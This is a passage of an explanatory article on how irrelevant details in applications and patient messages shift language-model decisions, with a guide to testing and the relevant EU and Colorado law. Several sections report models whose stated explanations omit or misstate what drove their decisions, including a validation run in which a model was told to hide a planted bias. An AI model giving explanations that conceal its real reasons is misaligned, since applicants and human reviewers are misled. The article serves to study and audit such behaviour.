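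In the same data, the share of each case's standard medical terms that Xia found in the replies fell from 37.1% for neutral messages to 30.3% for messages in a poorly educated style, a highly significant difference. The models had mostly kept the information but used the patient's own words, such as "a heavy pressure in the chest", so the drop could easily have been mistaken for a loss of information.

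These results are much more reassuring than the earlier ones, although they come from a test of a different decision. The models also recommended next steps and listed warning signs, but the study measured only how many words the replies had in common, not whether the advice was correct. Two replies could share nearly all their words even if only one recommended going to hospital. The cases were also complete records of common conditions, which the models diagnosed almost perfectly. Wording could matter more in harder or less complete cases.

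Even small models seem to tolerate typing errors when a case is clear. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) added severe typing errors to 150 triage cases and found that a model with 0.8 billion parameters changed at most 3% of its decisions. Similar errors changed 28% on a test of grammatical reasoning. The paper's explanation is that a medical case usually contains several signs of the same problem, so some remain readable.

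A model that ignores a patient's style must still respond to the patient's condition, which Xia never varied within a case. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) test this using 1,001 intensive care notes. They change one fact at a time, for example raising a heart rate from 89 to 120, and check whether the predicted risk of death moves in the right direction. The eight models differed considerably in how consistently they responded.

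Conversations are another gap, because a patient's manner can change the model's next question and therefore the facts it receives. A complete record provides the same facts however the patient talks. Xia describes a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues in which patients' communication style changed the advice of a conversational system.

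## Hiring, lending and university admissions

The triage researchers chose in advance which changes to a message to test, so they could find only effects they had already thought of. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model suggest the changes instead. This produced the result about Claude Sonnet 4 and religion, along with many others about hiring, lending and university admissions.

### An automated search for hidden factors

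The researchers used 1,336 résumés for a software engineering job, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The loan and university files are synthetic but draw on public data. Seven models from 2025 made the decisions: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. Each wrote out its reasoning before accepting or rejecting the applicant.

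The search has five parts:

1. OpenAI's o3 reads 30 files from a task and proposes factors that might sway a biased person, such as gender or tone. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
2. GPT-4.1-mini writes two versions of each file, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite.
3. GPT-5.2 checks the pairs, and the researchers discard factors whose two versions also differ in other ways.
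4. The tested model decides on each version once. The researchers then test whether the decisions that differ within a pair lean in one direction.
5. GPT-5-mini reads the explanations for those decisions. If more than 30% of them cite the factor as a reason, the researchers drop it, because its influence isn't hidden. They also drop factors that the model cites this often on the unaltered files.

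Giving the applicant's religion as a reason counts as citing it, and so does dismissing it as "not a factor". Merely repeating it in a summary doesn't count.

To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise applicants with a given feature and to hide this bias in its explanations. The search found 34 of the 40 planted biases and identified the direction correctly in all 34. When the researchers told the model to state its bias openly, the search excluded all 40 cases, as intended.

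### McNemar's test

The test in the fourth part, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs that flipped. If a factor has no effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose a model approves the formal version and rejects the casual one in 60 pairs, and does the reverse in 25. The statistic is 35² ÷ 85, or 14.4. If tone had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 7,000 experiments, which is a p-value of 0.00015.

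For a search that tests 90 factors, the Bonferroni correction lowers the usual 5% limit to about 0.06%, and the example still passes. The emotional stories in the study by Chun and Elkins produced 88 flips one way and 106 the other, which gives a statistic of only 1.7.

The statistic ignores the pairs that didn't flip, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect. In the example, the net shift is 3.5 percentage points if there were 1,000 pairs, but only 0.35 points if there were 10,000. Random sampling also produces flips, but on average equally many in each direction, so it can inflate the flip rate without creating a net shift.

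### What moved the decisions

The search found 52 hidden effects, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 points and averaging 3.4. Several that seemed different were versions of the same factor, such as changing an applicant's first name or pronouns. The table gives one example of each main kind.

| Factor that raised acceptance | Model and task | Net shift | Flips each way | Flip rate | Explanations citing it |
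|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 3.7 | 220 and 130 | 14% | 12.4% |
| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 6.0 | 120 and 30 | 10% | 1.7% |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B, loans | 4.4 | 100 and 30 | 9% | 2.4% |
| Flawless English | Gemma 3 12B, loans | 3.5 | 150 and 70 | 10% | 1.0% |
| Fluent Spanish | QwQ-32B, hiring | 4.0 | 70 and 20 | 8% | 11.8% |
| Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | 4.3 | 130 and 80 | 16% | 10.9% |

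*Net shifts are in percentage points. The flip counts and rates are approximate, calculated from the shifts, numbers of pairs and p-values that Arcuschin and colleagues report. The last column covers only flipped pairs.*

The flip rates are two to four times as large as the net shifts. For religion, about 350 of the 2,500 pairs flipped, but most of those flips were offset by flips in the opposite direction. Because each version was answered only once, it is impossible to tell how many flips were due to random sampling.

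Different factors affected different models, but every gender effect favoured women and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants. Some effects in the published tables are negative only because of how o3 labelled the factor. For example, a shift of −5.0 for "favours male" means that the model favoured women.

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence for this. They also tested only one occupation, so the preference for women might not hold for others, such as nursing.

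The researchers use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. This matters for language ability, because an employer could value Spanish even though the job description didn't ask for it. To find out what the model was responding to, they tested four languages on four other models, with 200 pairs for each combination. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect. This suggests the models were responding partly to an ethnic association and not just to a useful skill. The evidence is weak, though, because none of these results met the strict limit and Mandarin had the largest effect on one model.

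### Large effects that the search excludes

The search excludes influences that models mention in their explanations, and some of these are much larger. In one test, flawless English shifted hiring decisions by 21.5 points, and 79% of the explanations mentioned it. An address in the employer's city had a 20-point effect, and the explanations always mentioned it. The range of 1.5 to 6.0 points therefore describes influences that mostly go unmentioned, and an irrelevant detail that the explanations do mention could have a larger effect.

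A model may also have few hidden effects because its explanations mention more of what influences its decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast had no hidden effects in university admissions, but its explanations often discussed demographics and sometimes gave "diversity value" as a reason to admit someone.

### How well the pairs isolate a factor

Some of the effects may come from other differences between the two versions. In one pair about tone, the casual applicant wants a holiday to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal applicant wants a "much-needed" holiday with family. The versions therefore differ in the purpose of the loan as well as in tone, and Gemma 3 27B rejected the casual one because of its purpose.

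Another experiment makes small shifts harder to attribute to particular factors. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B judge résumés that varied in nine ways, and wrote each set of versions three times. The search had flagged four of these factors, including race and gender, in other models, and they shifted acceptance by an average of 1.6 points. The other five, which included a professional email address and skill with Microsoft Office, shifted it by 2.0 points. Some of those five are relevant to a job and should have some effect, but without a paraphrase control like the one in the triage re-analysis, it is unclear how much of a 2-point shift comes from the factor itself.

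The larger effects are more convincing, especially where the flips are as lopsided as 120 to 30. They also tend to recur. When the researchers repeated the loan search five times with Gemma 3 12B, they found a gender effect every time and effects of tone and English in four of the five runs, and no effect changed direction.

The published 95% confidence intervals are wider than they need to be, because the formula behind them is for two separate groups of applicants and ignores the pairing. For 17 of the 52 effects, the interval includes zero. That normally means a result could be due to chance, but it is a less serious weakness here because of the extra width.

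### Explicit rules and open judgement

Chun and Elkins, in their January 2026 study, found almost no effect when they added emotional stories to rule-bound decisions. They report the size of the effect as Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

If a neutral passage leads to approval half the time, an h of 0.3 means an emotional story raises the rate to about 65%, and an h of 0.8 means it raises the rate to about 86%. The study's result was an h of 0.003, equivalent to a rise to 50.15%.

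Chun and Elkins contrast this with values of 0.3 to 0.8 in research on people. The closest comparison is a review of 48 studies, which found that jurors were still influenced by evidence a judge had told them to disregard. But nobody gave the experiment's nine cases to human decision-makers, so the hundredfold difference the paper describes is only a rough estimate.

The main experiment's 95% confidence interval ran from −1.7 to +1.4 points, which was narrow enough to detect an average shift of the size that Arcuschin and colleagues typically found. The difference in results must therefore come from the decisions, the added text or the models.

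Explicit rules are a plausible explanation. In Chun and Elkins's mortgage case, the applicant's credit score is below the lender's minimum, so approval is wrong whatever the story. Arcuschin and colleagues gave their models no such threshold. For admissions, they told the model to act as an experienced officer at a highly selective university and consider "all relevant factors". An applicant with strong grades and a weak test score could reasonably be accepted or rejected, so a small influence could decide the outcome.

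Chun and Elkins also tried looser versions of their test:

| Condition | Net shift towards approval | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | −0.1 | −1.7 to +1.4 |
| No instruction to ignore the story | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
| Story placed among the facts, with no rule against using it | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |
| Three ambiguous cases | +2.3 | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| The ambiguous academic case alone | +8.2 | −1.5 to +17.9 |

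*Percentage points, from Chun and Elkins.*

None of these shifts is statistically significant, and the paper presents them as further evidence of robustness. That conclusion is too strong for the looser conditions, whose intervals extend well beyond the researchers' 3-point margin for a negligible effect and include shifts as large as those for tone and religion. The largest estimate comes from a case that required the model to judge whether a student had made "substantial progress", a decision one would expect a story to affect. However, there are too few cases to treat this as more than a hint.

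Models also applied some rules more reliably than others. When the researchers changed a fact that should have changed the decision, the models responded correctly 97% to 100% of the time in four financial and medical cases. They responded correctly only 44% and 55% of the time in two academic cases that depended on whether a student's documents were good enough. A written rule may give less protection when applying it requires judgement.

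In a later extension to five immigration cases, emotional stories produced a small average shift of 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.1. The shift was 6.1 points in Llama-3-8B, a small older model, so even with clear rules, some models are affected more than others.

The two studies are hard to compare because they also differed in the text they added, and their main experiments had only one model in common, Grok 4.1 Fast. A story about hardship might have less influence than a name or a religion. Neither study ran a direct test, which would add the sentence about religion to the mortgage case, with and without the credit-score rule.

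### Noisy text and measured bias

Organisations also use language models to measure bias, by having them judge whether a text favours or disparages someone. In September 2026, Ryu and colleagues found that typing errors in the text can make these measurements too high. Llama-3.1-8B judged that 45% of the clean passages supported a stereotype-related claim about one of the two people in each passage. This rose to 51% when the researchers added typing errors without changing what the passages stated.

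Adding informal spelling and removing punctuation as well made the problem worse for the less robust models:

| Judge | Typing errors only | All three kinds of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 and 2 | 288 and 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 and 20 | 178 and 19 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 and 9 | 36 and 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 and 24 | 28 and 38 |

*Judgements that changed from "neither" to naming a person, followed by those that changed the other way, out of 3,822.*

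The passages came from only 42 questions with different names filled in, but a few odd questions didn't produce the imbalance. With all three kinds of noise, Llama's changes leaned towards naming a person on 41 of the questions and were evenly split on the other.

Ryu and colleagues suggest that a model has to process the whole passage to determine that it supports neither person, but can pick someone based on one legible fragment. Alternatively, the models may simply have matched misspelt names to the nearest option. The researchers didn't check whether the newly chosen person was the one the stereotype targets, so the result shows that the models became too likely to pick someone, but it doesn't show that they became more prejudiced.

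Noise can also distort comparisons between groups. Across the four judges, it produced 102 new judgements of bias about religion and 101 about disability, but only 39 about gender. Someone measuring bias in messy text could therefore wrongly conclude that bias was worse for religion than for gender.

To test whether English proficiency affects lending decisions, Arcuschin and colleagues compared flawless loan applications with ones full of grammatical errors. The Gemma models may have penalised applicants for poor English, or the errors may have made the financial details harder to process. Testing applications with random typing errors of the kind a fluent writer makes would help to distinguish these explanations.

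### Whether explanations reveal a word's influence

An applicant normally sees only one decision and its explanation, which can look reasonable on its own. In one of the loan pairs, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled this "exceptionally high for a janitor", flagged possible fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model labelled the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan. The income was odd enough to make suspicion sensible, so someone who read only the rejection would have had no reason to think ethnicity played a part.

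A model's explanation can also include a detail that has no effect on its decision. Chun and Elkins found that DeepSeek R1's reasoning included the emotional story in every case that contained one, but described it as irrelevant. The two reasoning models they tested showed no significant shift in decisions. Searching explanations for a sensitive word would therefore flag some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones.

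Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to make its explanations more complete. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same base model but lacks the reasoning training. On loan decisions, both models cited about 97% of the influential factors often enough for the search to exclude them, and each had three hidden effects left.

Asking a model which words mattered is also unreliable. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, deleted one earlier word at a time while a model was reasoning and checked whether its most likely next word changed. In one example, the most likely next word was "complete" (probability 14.4%). Deleting an earlier "and" lowered this to 8.5%, so "significant" (12.1%) became the most likely. When asked whether deleting "and" would make a difference, the same model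 answered no.

They repeated this with four open models on questions about mathematics and general knowledge. Two Qwen models wrongly denied the influence of 31% to 80% of the words whose deletion had changed the model's next word, depending on the model and the test. For two Gemma models, the figure was 11% to 46%. Larger models were not consistently better.

A change of one word may not matter, since "complete" and "significant" had similar probabilities and the rest of the answer might have been the same. The researchers therefore also measured how much each word in the question affected the whole response:

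influence = | average log-probability without the word − average log-probability with it |

The average is over all the tokens in the model's original response. A word counted as influential if deleting it changed the average by at least 0.1. A drop of that size makes a 100-token response about 22,000 times less likely. The models denied the influence of 9% to 68% of these words.

The second set of figures is less trustworthy than the first because the prompt described common function words as almost always filler, which biased the models towards answering that such words did not matter. The prompt for the next-word test contained no such description.

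Jiang and colleagues then tested whether these words were making the model less accurate. For each question, they found the most influential word that the model had labelled irrelevant, blocked the model's direct access to it and had the model answer again. The blocked words were mostly connectives, pronouns, determiners such as "the", and negations. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 72.3% to 81.2% for the smallest model, and from 91.6% to 93.4% for the largest. Blocking a random word instead raised the smallest model's accuracy only to 73.5%.

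These models could often recognise that a word was irrelevant to the question, but not that it was affecting their answer. This is a failure of self-prediction and doesn't imply that the models were hiding anything. The experiment didn't include applications or any of the leading commercial models, so its rates can't be applied directly to screening.

A model can give the right answer but a wrong explanation. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched for small changes to a question that cause this. In one question, three children have 9, 5 and 2 balloons. After the researchers inserted a few stray tokens, a small DeepSeek model correctly answered 16, but in its explanation it turned some of the tokens into a fourth child with 2 balloons and reached a total of 18. The researchers had made the model answer before it explained, so the explanation could not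 have produced the answer. The same is true of any screening system that gives its verdict before its reasons.

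## Testing and running a model that screens people

A model's explanation can omit what influenced its decision, so an organisation that uses a model for screening has to test the decisions themselves. Balanced training data and more reasoning can make a model's decisions more consistent, but an organisation that buys access to a finished model mainly controls the instructions, the documents it sends and how it uses the answers.

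### Ten thousand applications

Suppose a lender sends 10,000 applications to a model, which passes 4,000 of them. The lender then runs them again with a line of irrelevant text at the top of each, such as the header of a scanned form. This time, 300 applications (3%) change from pass to fail, and another 300 change from fail to pass. The model still passes 4,000, so comparing pass rates would not reveal that 600 people got a different decision, including 7.5% of those who originally passed.

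These flips would mostly affect borderline applicants. Suppose the model in effect scores each application and passes those above a threshold, and the header randomly raises or lowers each score. If these changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, about two thirds of them are smaller than 3 points.

| Distance from the threshold | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 37% |
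| 3 points | 16% |
| 6 points | 2.3% |
| 10 points | 0.04% |

An applicant 10 points above the threshold has almost no chance of losing the loan because of a header, while an applicant 1 point above it has more than a one-in-three chance. Real models follow this pattern less closely. In the exam experiment with invented words, uncertainty about a question only modestly predicted the size of the change.

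A test made up of obvious cases will find few flips. Testers can add extra borderline cases, but they then have to weight the results to match the real mix. For example, if borderline cases flip 40% of the time and the others 2%, a test with equal numbers of both will have a flip rate of 21%. If only a tenth of real applications are borderline, the rate in use will be 5.8%.

In medical triage, the direction of a flip isn't enough either, because its harm depends on whether the patient needed care. Suppose the 10,000 cases are patients' messages, and the same 600 answers flip:

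| Change in advice | Needed care | Did not need care |
|---|---|---|
| From "come in" to "stay at home" | 40 | 260 |
| From "stay at home" to "come in" | 20 | 280 |

The model now misses 20 more illnesses (40 new misses minus 20 corrected) and recommends 20 more unneeded appointments (280 minus 260). Accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points, but 40 people who need care have lost their appointments. The hospital should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

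### Voting over rewordings

An organisation can reduce general instability by giving the model the same case several times in harmlessly different wordings and taking the majority answer. If each run passes the case with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least three out of five pass it is:

P(majority passes) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If a case passes 70% of the time, the chance that most of five runs pass it is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or about 84%. With 25 runs it is about 98%. But a case that passes exactly half the time still has a 50% chance of passing however many runs there are, so voting helps least with the closest cases. Voting also helps less if the rewordings are so alike that they tend to produce the same mistake.

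Voting can't remove a directional effect, because the word that causes it is present in every run. Suppose that mentioning a religion lowers an applicant's chance of passing each run from 70% to 40%, a loss of 30 percentage points. With a majority vote over five runs, the chance falls from 84% to 32%, so voting increases the loss to 52 points. Voting reduces the loss for an applicant further from the threshold. A fall from 95% to 85% on each run becomes a fall of about 2.5 points after voting.

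Rewording applications can remove some cues. For example, rewriting them all in the same formal tone would hide differences in tone. But it could also drop or change a fact, so someone would have to check every rewritten application. Varying the instructions is safer, because staff can check five versions once and use them for every applicant.

### Comparing methods for steadier answers

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compares five methods for making models less sensitive to the format of a prompt, such as its spacing, capital letters and punctuation. It tests them on 52 multiple-choice or classification tasks, using eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The main measure is the spread, the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy across ten formats. The baseline is an ordinary prompt with two worked examples.

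| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch Calibration | Subtracts each answer's average score across a batch of cases | Smaller spread in 6 of 8 models, higher accuracy in all 8 |
| Template Ensembles | Averages the probability of each answer over several formats | Smaller spread in 4 of 8 models, lower accuracy |
| Sensitivity-Aware Decoding | Penalises answers that are sensitive to random changes in the tokens | Worst average rank for quality of answers |
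| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Trains the model on the same examples in many formats | Much higher accuracy, but smaller spread in only 1 of 8 models |
| Fine-tuning with a consistency penalty | Also penalises different outputs for different formats | Larger spread and lower accuracy than fine-tuning without the penalty |

*Results from Seleznyov and colleagues. "Smaller spread" means a statistically significant reduction compared with the baseline.*

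Batch Calibration did best overall, but it is poorly suited to screening. It works as if the possible answers were about equally common, whereas a selective employer might reject nine applicants in ten. When the researchers made one answer correct in 90% of cases, Batch Calibration's average rank among the methods worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, behind the baseline's 2.7. It also makes each decision depend on the rest of the batch, so the same application could pass in one batch and fail in another.

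Batch Calibration also needs the model's internal scores, which commercial providers don't always share. Seleznyov and colleagues therefore tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 with a majority vote over formats, which needs only the answers. On ten of the tasks, voting cut the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, and accuracy stayed about the same. The spread shrank in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Without voting, it reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

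Where the probabilities of the permitted answers are available, a simpler change is to take the most probable one instead of letting the model write its answer. In the researchers' tests, this made models steadier. For Gemma 2 9B, it raised accuracy from 55% to 66% and reduced the standard deviation across formats from about 16 points to under 2.

These results are only indirect evidence about flips, because decisions can change even when accuracy varies little. The experiment also varied the format of the whole prompt rather than adding irrelevant words to a case.

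More recent training methods also leave models sensitive to wording. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four open models with up to 8 billion parameters on many wordings of each task, then tested them on new kinds of task. Performance with the worst wording usually improved, most of all in the smaller models, but the gap between the best and worst wordings remained 40% to 57% of performance under every method. Two methods that penalised inconsistency mostly did no better than training on one wording at a time. The penalties worked on the training tasks but didn't carry over to new ones, much as older classifiers that learned to ignore one tautology still reacted to another.

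### A test an organisation could run

Since no method reliably removes the problem, an organisation has to measure how much of it remains in its own system. The following test combines the safeguards that the earlier experiments used or lacked:

1. Draw real past cases at random, and add extra borderline ones. Have qualified people decide the right answer for each without seeing the model's.
2. Write a second version of each case that differs only in the irrelevant feature, such as a name, a header or a sentence about a hobby.
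3. Write a neutral rewording that changes about as much text, and have someone check that the facts are the same.
4. Write another version in which a fact that should change the decision is different.
5. Run every version through the complete system, including any voting. Run the unchanged version again to measure the noise floor, and repeat the whole procedure several times.
6. Count the flips in each direction separately, and divide them by whether the new decision is right.
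7. Report the worst-hit tenth of cases as well as the average. Use half of the runs to find these cases and the other half to measure them.
8. Repeat the test whenever the model, its settings or the instructions change.

The organisation should also decide beforehand how large a shift it will accept, since almost any result can look tolerable afterwards.

Here is an invented result for 2,000 cases:

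| Second version | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Flip rate | Net shift towards failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text again | 30 | 30 | 3.0% | 0 |
| Neutral rewording | 60 | 56 | 5.8% | 0.2 points |
| Irrelevant feature | 130 | 50 | 9.0% | 4.0 points |

About a third of the flips after adding the feature would have happened with no change, and rewording accounts for roughly another third. But rewording produced almost no net shift, so the feature has a directional effect of about 3.8 points, which voting would not remove.

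A small test can easily miss such an effect. If *f* is the flip rate, *d* the net shift (both as fractions) and *n* the number of pairs, the uncertainty in the net shift is approximately:

standard error = √( (f − d²) / n )

With 200 pairs, a flip rate of 6% and no net shift, the standard error is 1.7 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 points either way. That margin is as large as the average hidden effect that Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring, lending and admissions. Detecting a 1-point shift 80% of the time would require about 4,700 pairs. Comparing the feature with a rewording would require more, because both measurements are uncertain. A small employer may never have that many cases, so its vendor or a group of employers would have to run the test.

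The fourth step guards against a model that is stable because it ignores the evidence. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, propose a similar check before anyone relies on a model as a judge. They add increasing amounts of noise to the input, repeat each level five times and test whether accuracy falls. With GPT-5-mini, accuracy fell significantly on all four of their text datasets but on only 49 of 138 classification datasets made up mainly of numbers. On the others, the model may have relied on something other than the numbers. In some cases it may also have had little accuracy to lose, because it tended to be less accurate on those datasets before noise was added.

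Repeating the test after a model change matters because the exam experiment suggests that irrelevant words may change the new model's judgements in different cases, even if its average accuracy is higher.

### Extracting the facts first

An organisation can also keep irrelevant text away from the decision by splitting the work into two steps. The first step reads the application and fills in a form with only the facts that matter, such as income, debts and credit score. The second step decides from the form alone. If the form has no space for religion or hobbies, a sentence about them can't directly influence the second step. If the rule is a minimum credit score, ordinary software can make the comparison and will give the same answer every time.

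This moves the risk to the extraction step. Irrelevant words can still cause false entries, as mentions of alcohol did when Sakib and colleagues used models to extract drug use from hospital notes. But these errors are easier to find than errors in a judgement such as "promising candidate", because a checker can compare each entry with a specific line in the document.

The method works best for decisions with explicit rules. If a university wants to consider an applicant's whole history, a form will leave out some of what it wants to know, and choosing what to leave out itself requires judging what is relevant. An extractor that writes free-text summaries could also carry over the applicant's tone.

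### Referring unstable cases to people

Disagreement between runs can show which cases need a person. Suppose an organisation runs each case five times and refers it to staff unless all five answers agree. A case that passes 70% of the time will go to staff 83% of the time, compared with 5% for a case that passes 99% of the time. If 1,000 of the 10,000 applications are of the first kind and the rest are of the second, staff will receive about 1,270, most of them borderline.

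Referring cases to staff only when the model's answers disagree misses consistent errors, as voting does. If an irrelevant word makes the model reject an applicant in all five runs, the answers agree and nobody reviews the case. The organisation should therefore also send staff a random sample of the unanimous decisions. Reviewers should decide before they see the model's answer, because a persuasive explanation could lead them to repeat the model's mistake.

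People are inconsistent too, so referring cases to them helps only if they do better than the model. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, individual physicians agreed with the majority of three physicians on 90.5% of triage answers. If each physician's own answer counted towards that majority, every disagreement was one physician outvoted by two. The three would then have been split in more than a quarter of cases, and two picked at random would have disagreed about 19% of the time, which makes a model with a flip rate of 6% seem steady.

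The two figures measure different things, though. The physicians' figure reflects disagreement between people reading the same message, perhaps because the message was ambiguous, while the model's reflects changes in its own answers after an edit that should make no difference. A fair comparison would give the same person both versions of a case, far enough apart that they forget the first, and count how often their answer changes. The physicians' figure also comes from only ten people.

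Even if people flipped their decisions just as often, their errors would be less uniform. A rejected applicant can apply to another employer, whose recruiter will have different habits. If both employers use the same model with similar instructions, the same irrelevant word may count against the applicant twice. Human inconsistency is therefore a good reason to tolerate some flips, but it doesn't justify accepting a model whose decisions an irrelevant word consistently shifts in one direction.

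### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently on both throughout their life cycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and their instructions must state their accuracy. The article sets no maximum flip rate, but a provider whose system reverses decisions because of a header would struggle to show that it is robust.

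These duties don't apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those that form part of regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The original date for the first group was 2 August 2026. That group includes systems used in employment, education and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary) and systems that assess people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

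The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites delays in preparing technical standards. A system that meets the official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. By October 2026, only one official standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers how providers manage quality. Providers therefore have no official robustness standard to test against.

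In the United States, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about hiring, lending, education, health care and some other services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies when a system's output affects such a decision and is more than a trivial factor in it. The organisation must tell people that it uses the system. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, it must also describe the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask for a human to reconsider the decision, and the organisation must offer this "to the extent commercially reasonable".

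The law requires more of this review than a signature on the model's verdict. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision, must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. Developers must also notify the organisations that use their systems of updates likely to materially affect the results, so those organisations would know when to repeat their tests.

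But the Colorado law sets no standard for accuracy or robustness, and its other remedies don't address this problem well. People can correct inaccurate personal data, but a sentence about someone's religion can be accurate and still change the decision. They can't demand that a score or prediction be corrected. Human review could reverse the decision, but applicants have no way of knowing that they would have passed with different wording.

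Early enforcement may also be light. Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix is possible, before taking action, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The detailed rules were still in draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but objects that this plan isn't binding and asks for at least another year to comply. Under such a policy, an organisation that had never tested for unstable decisions would be unlikely to be a first target.

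California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover only systems that make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employer that sent only its unstable cases to such a person would still be deciding the others without human involvement.
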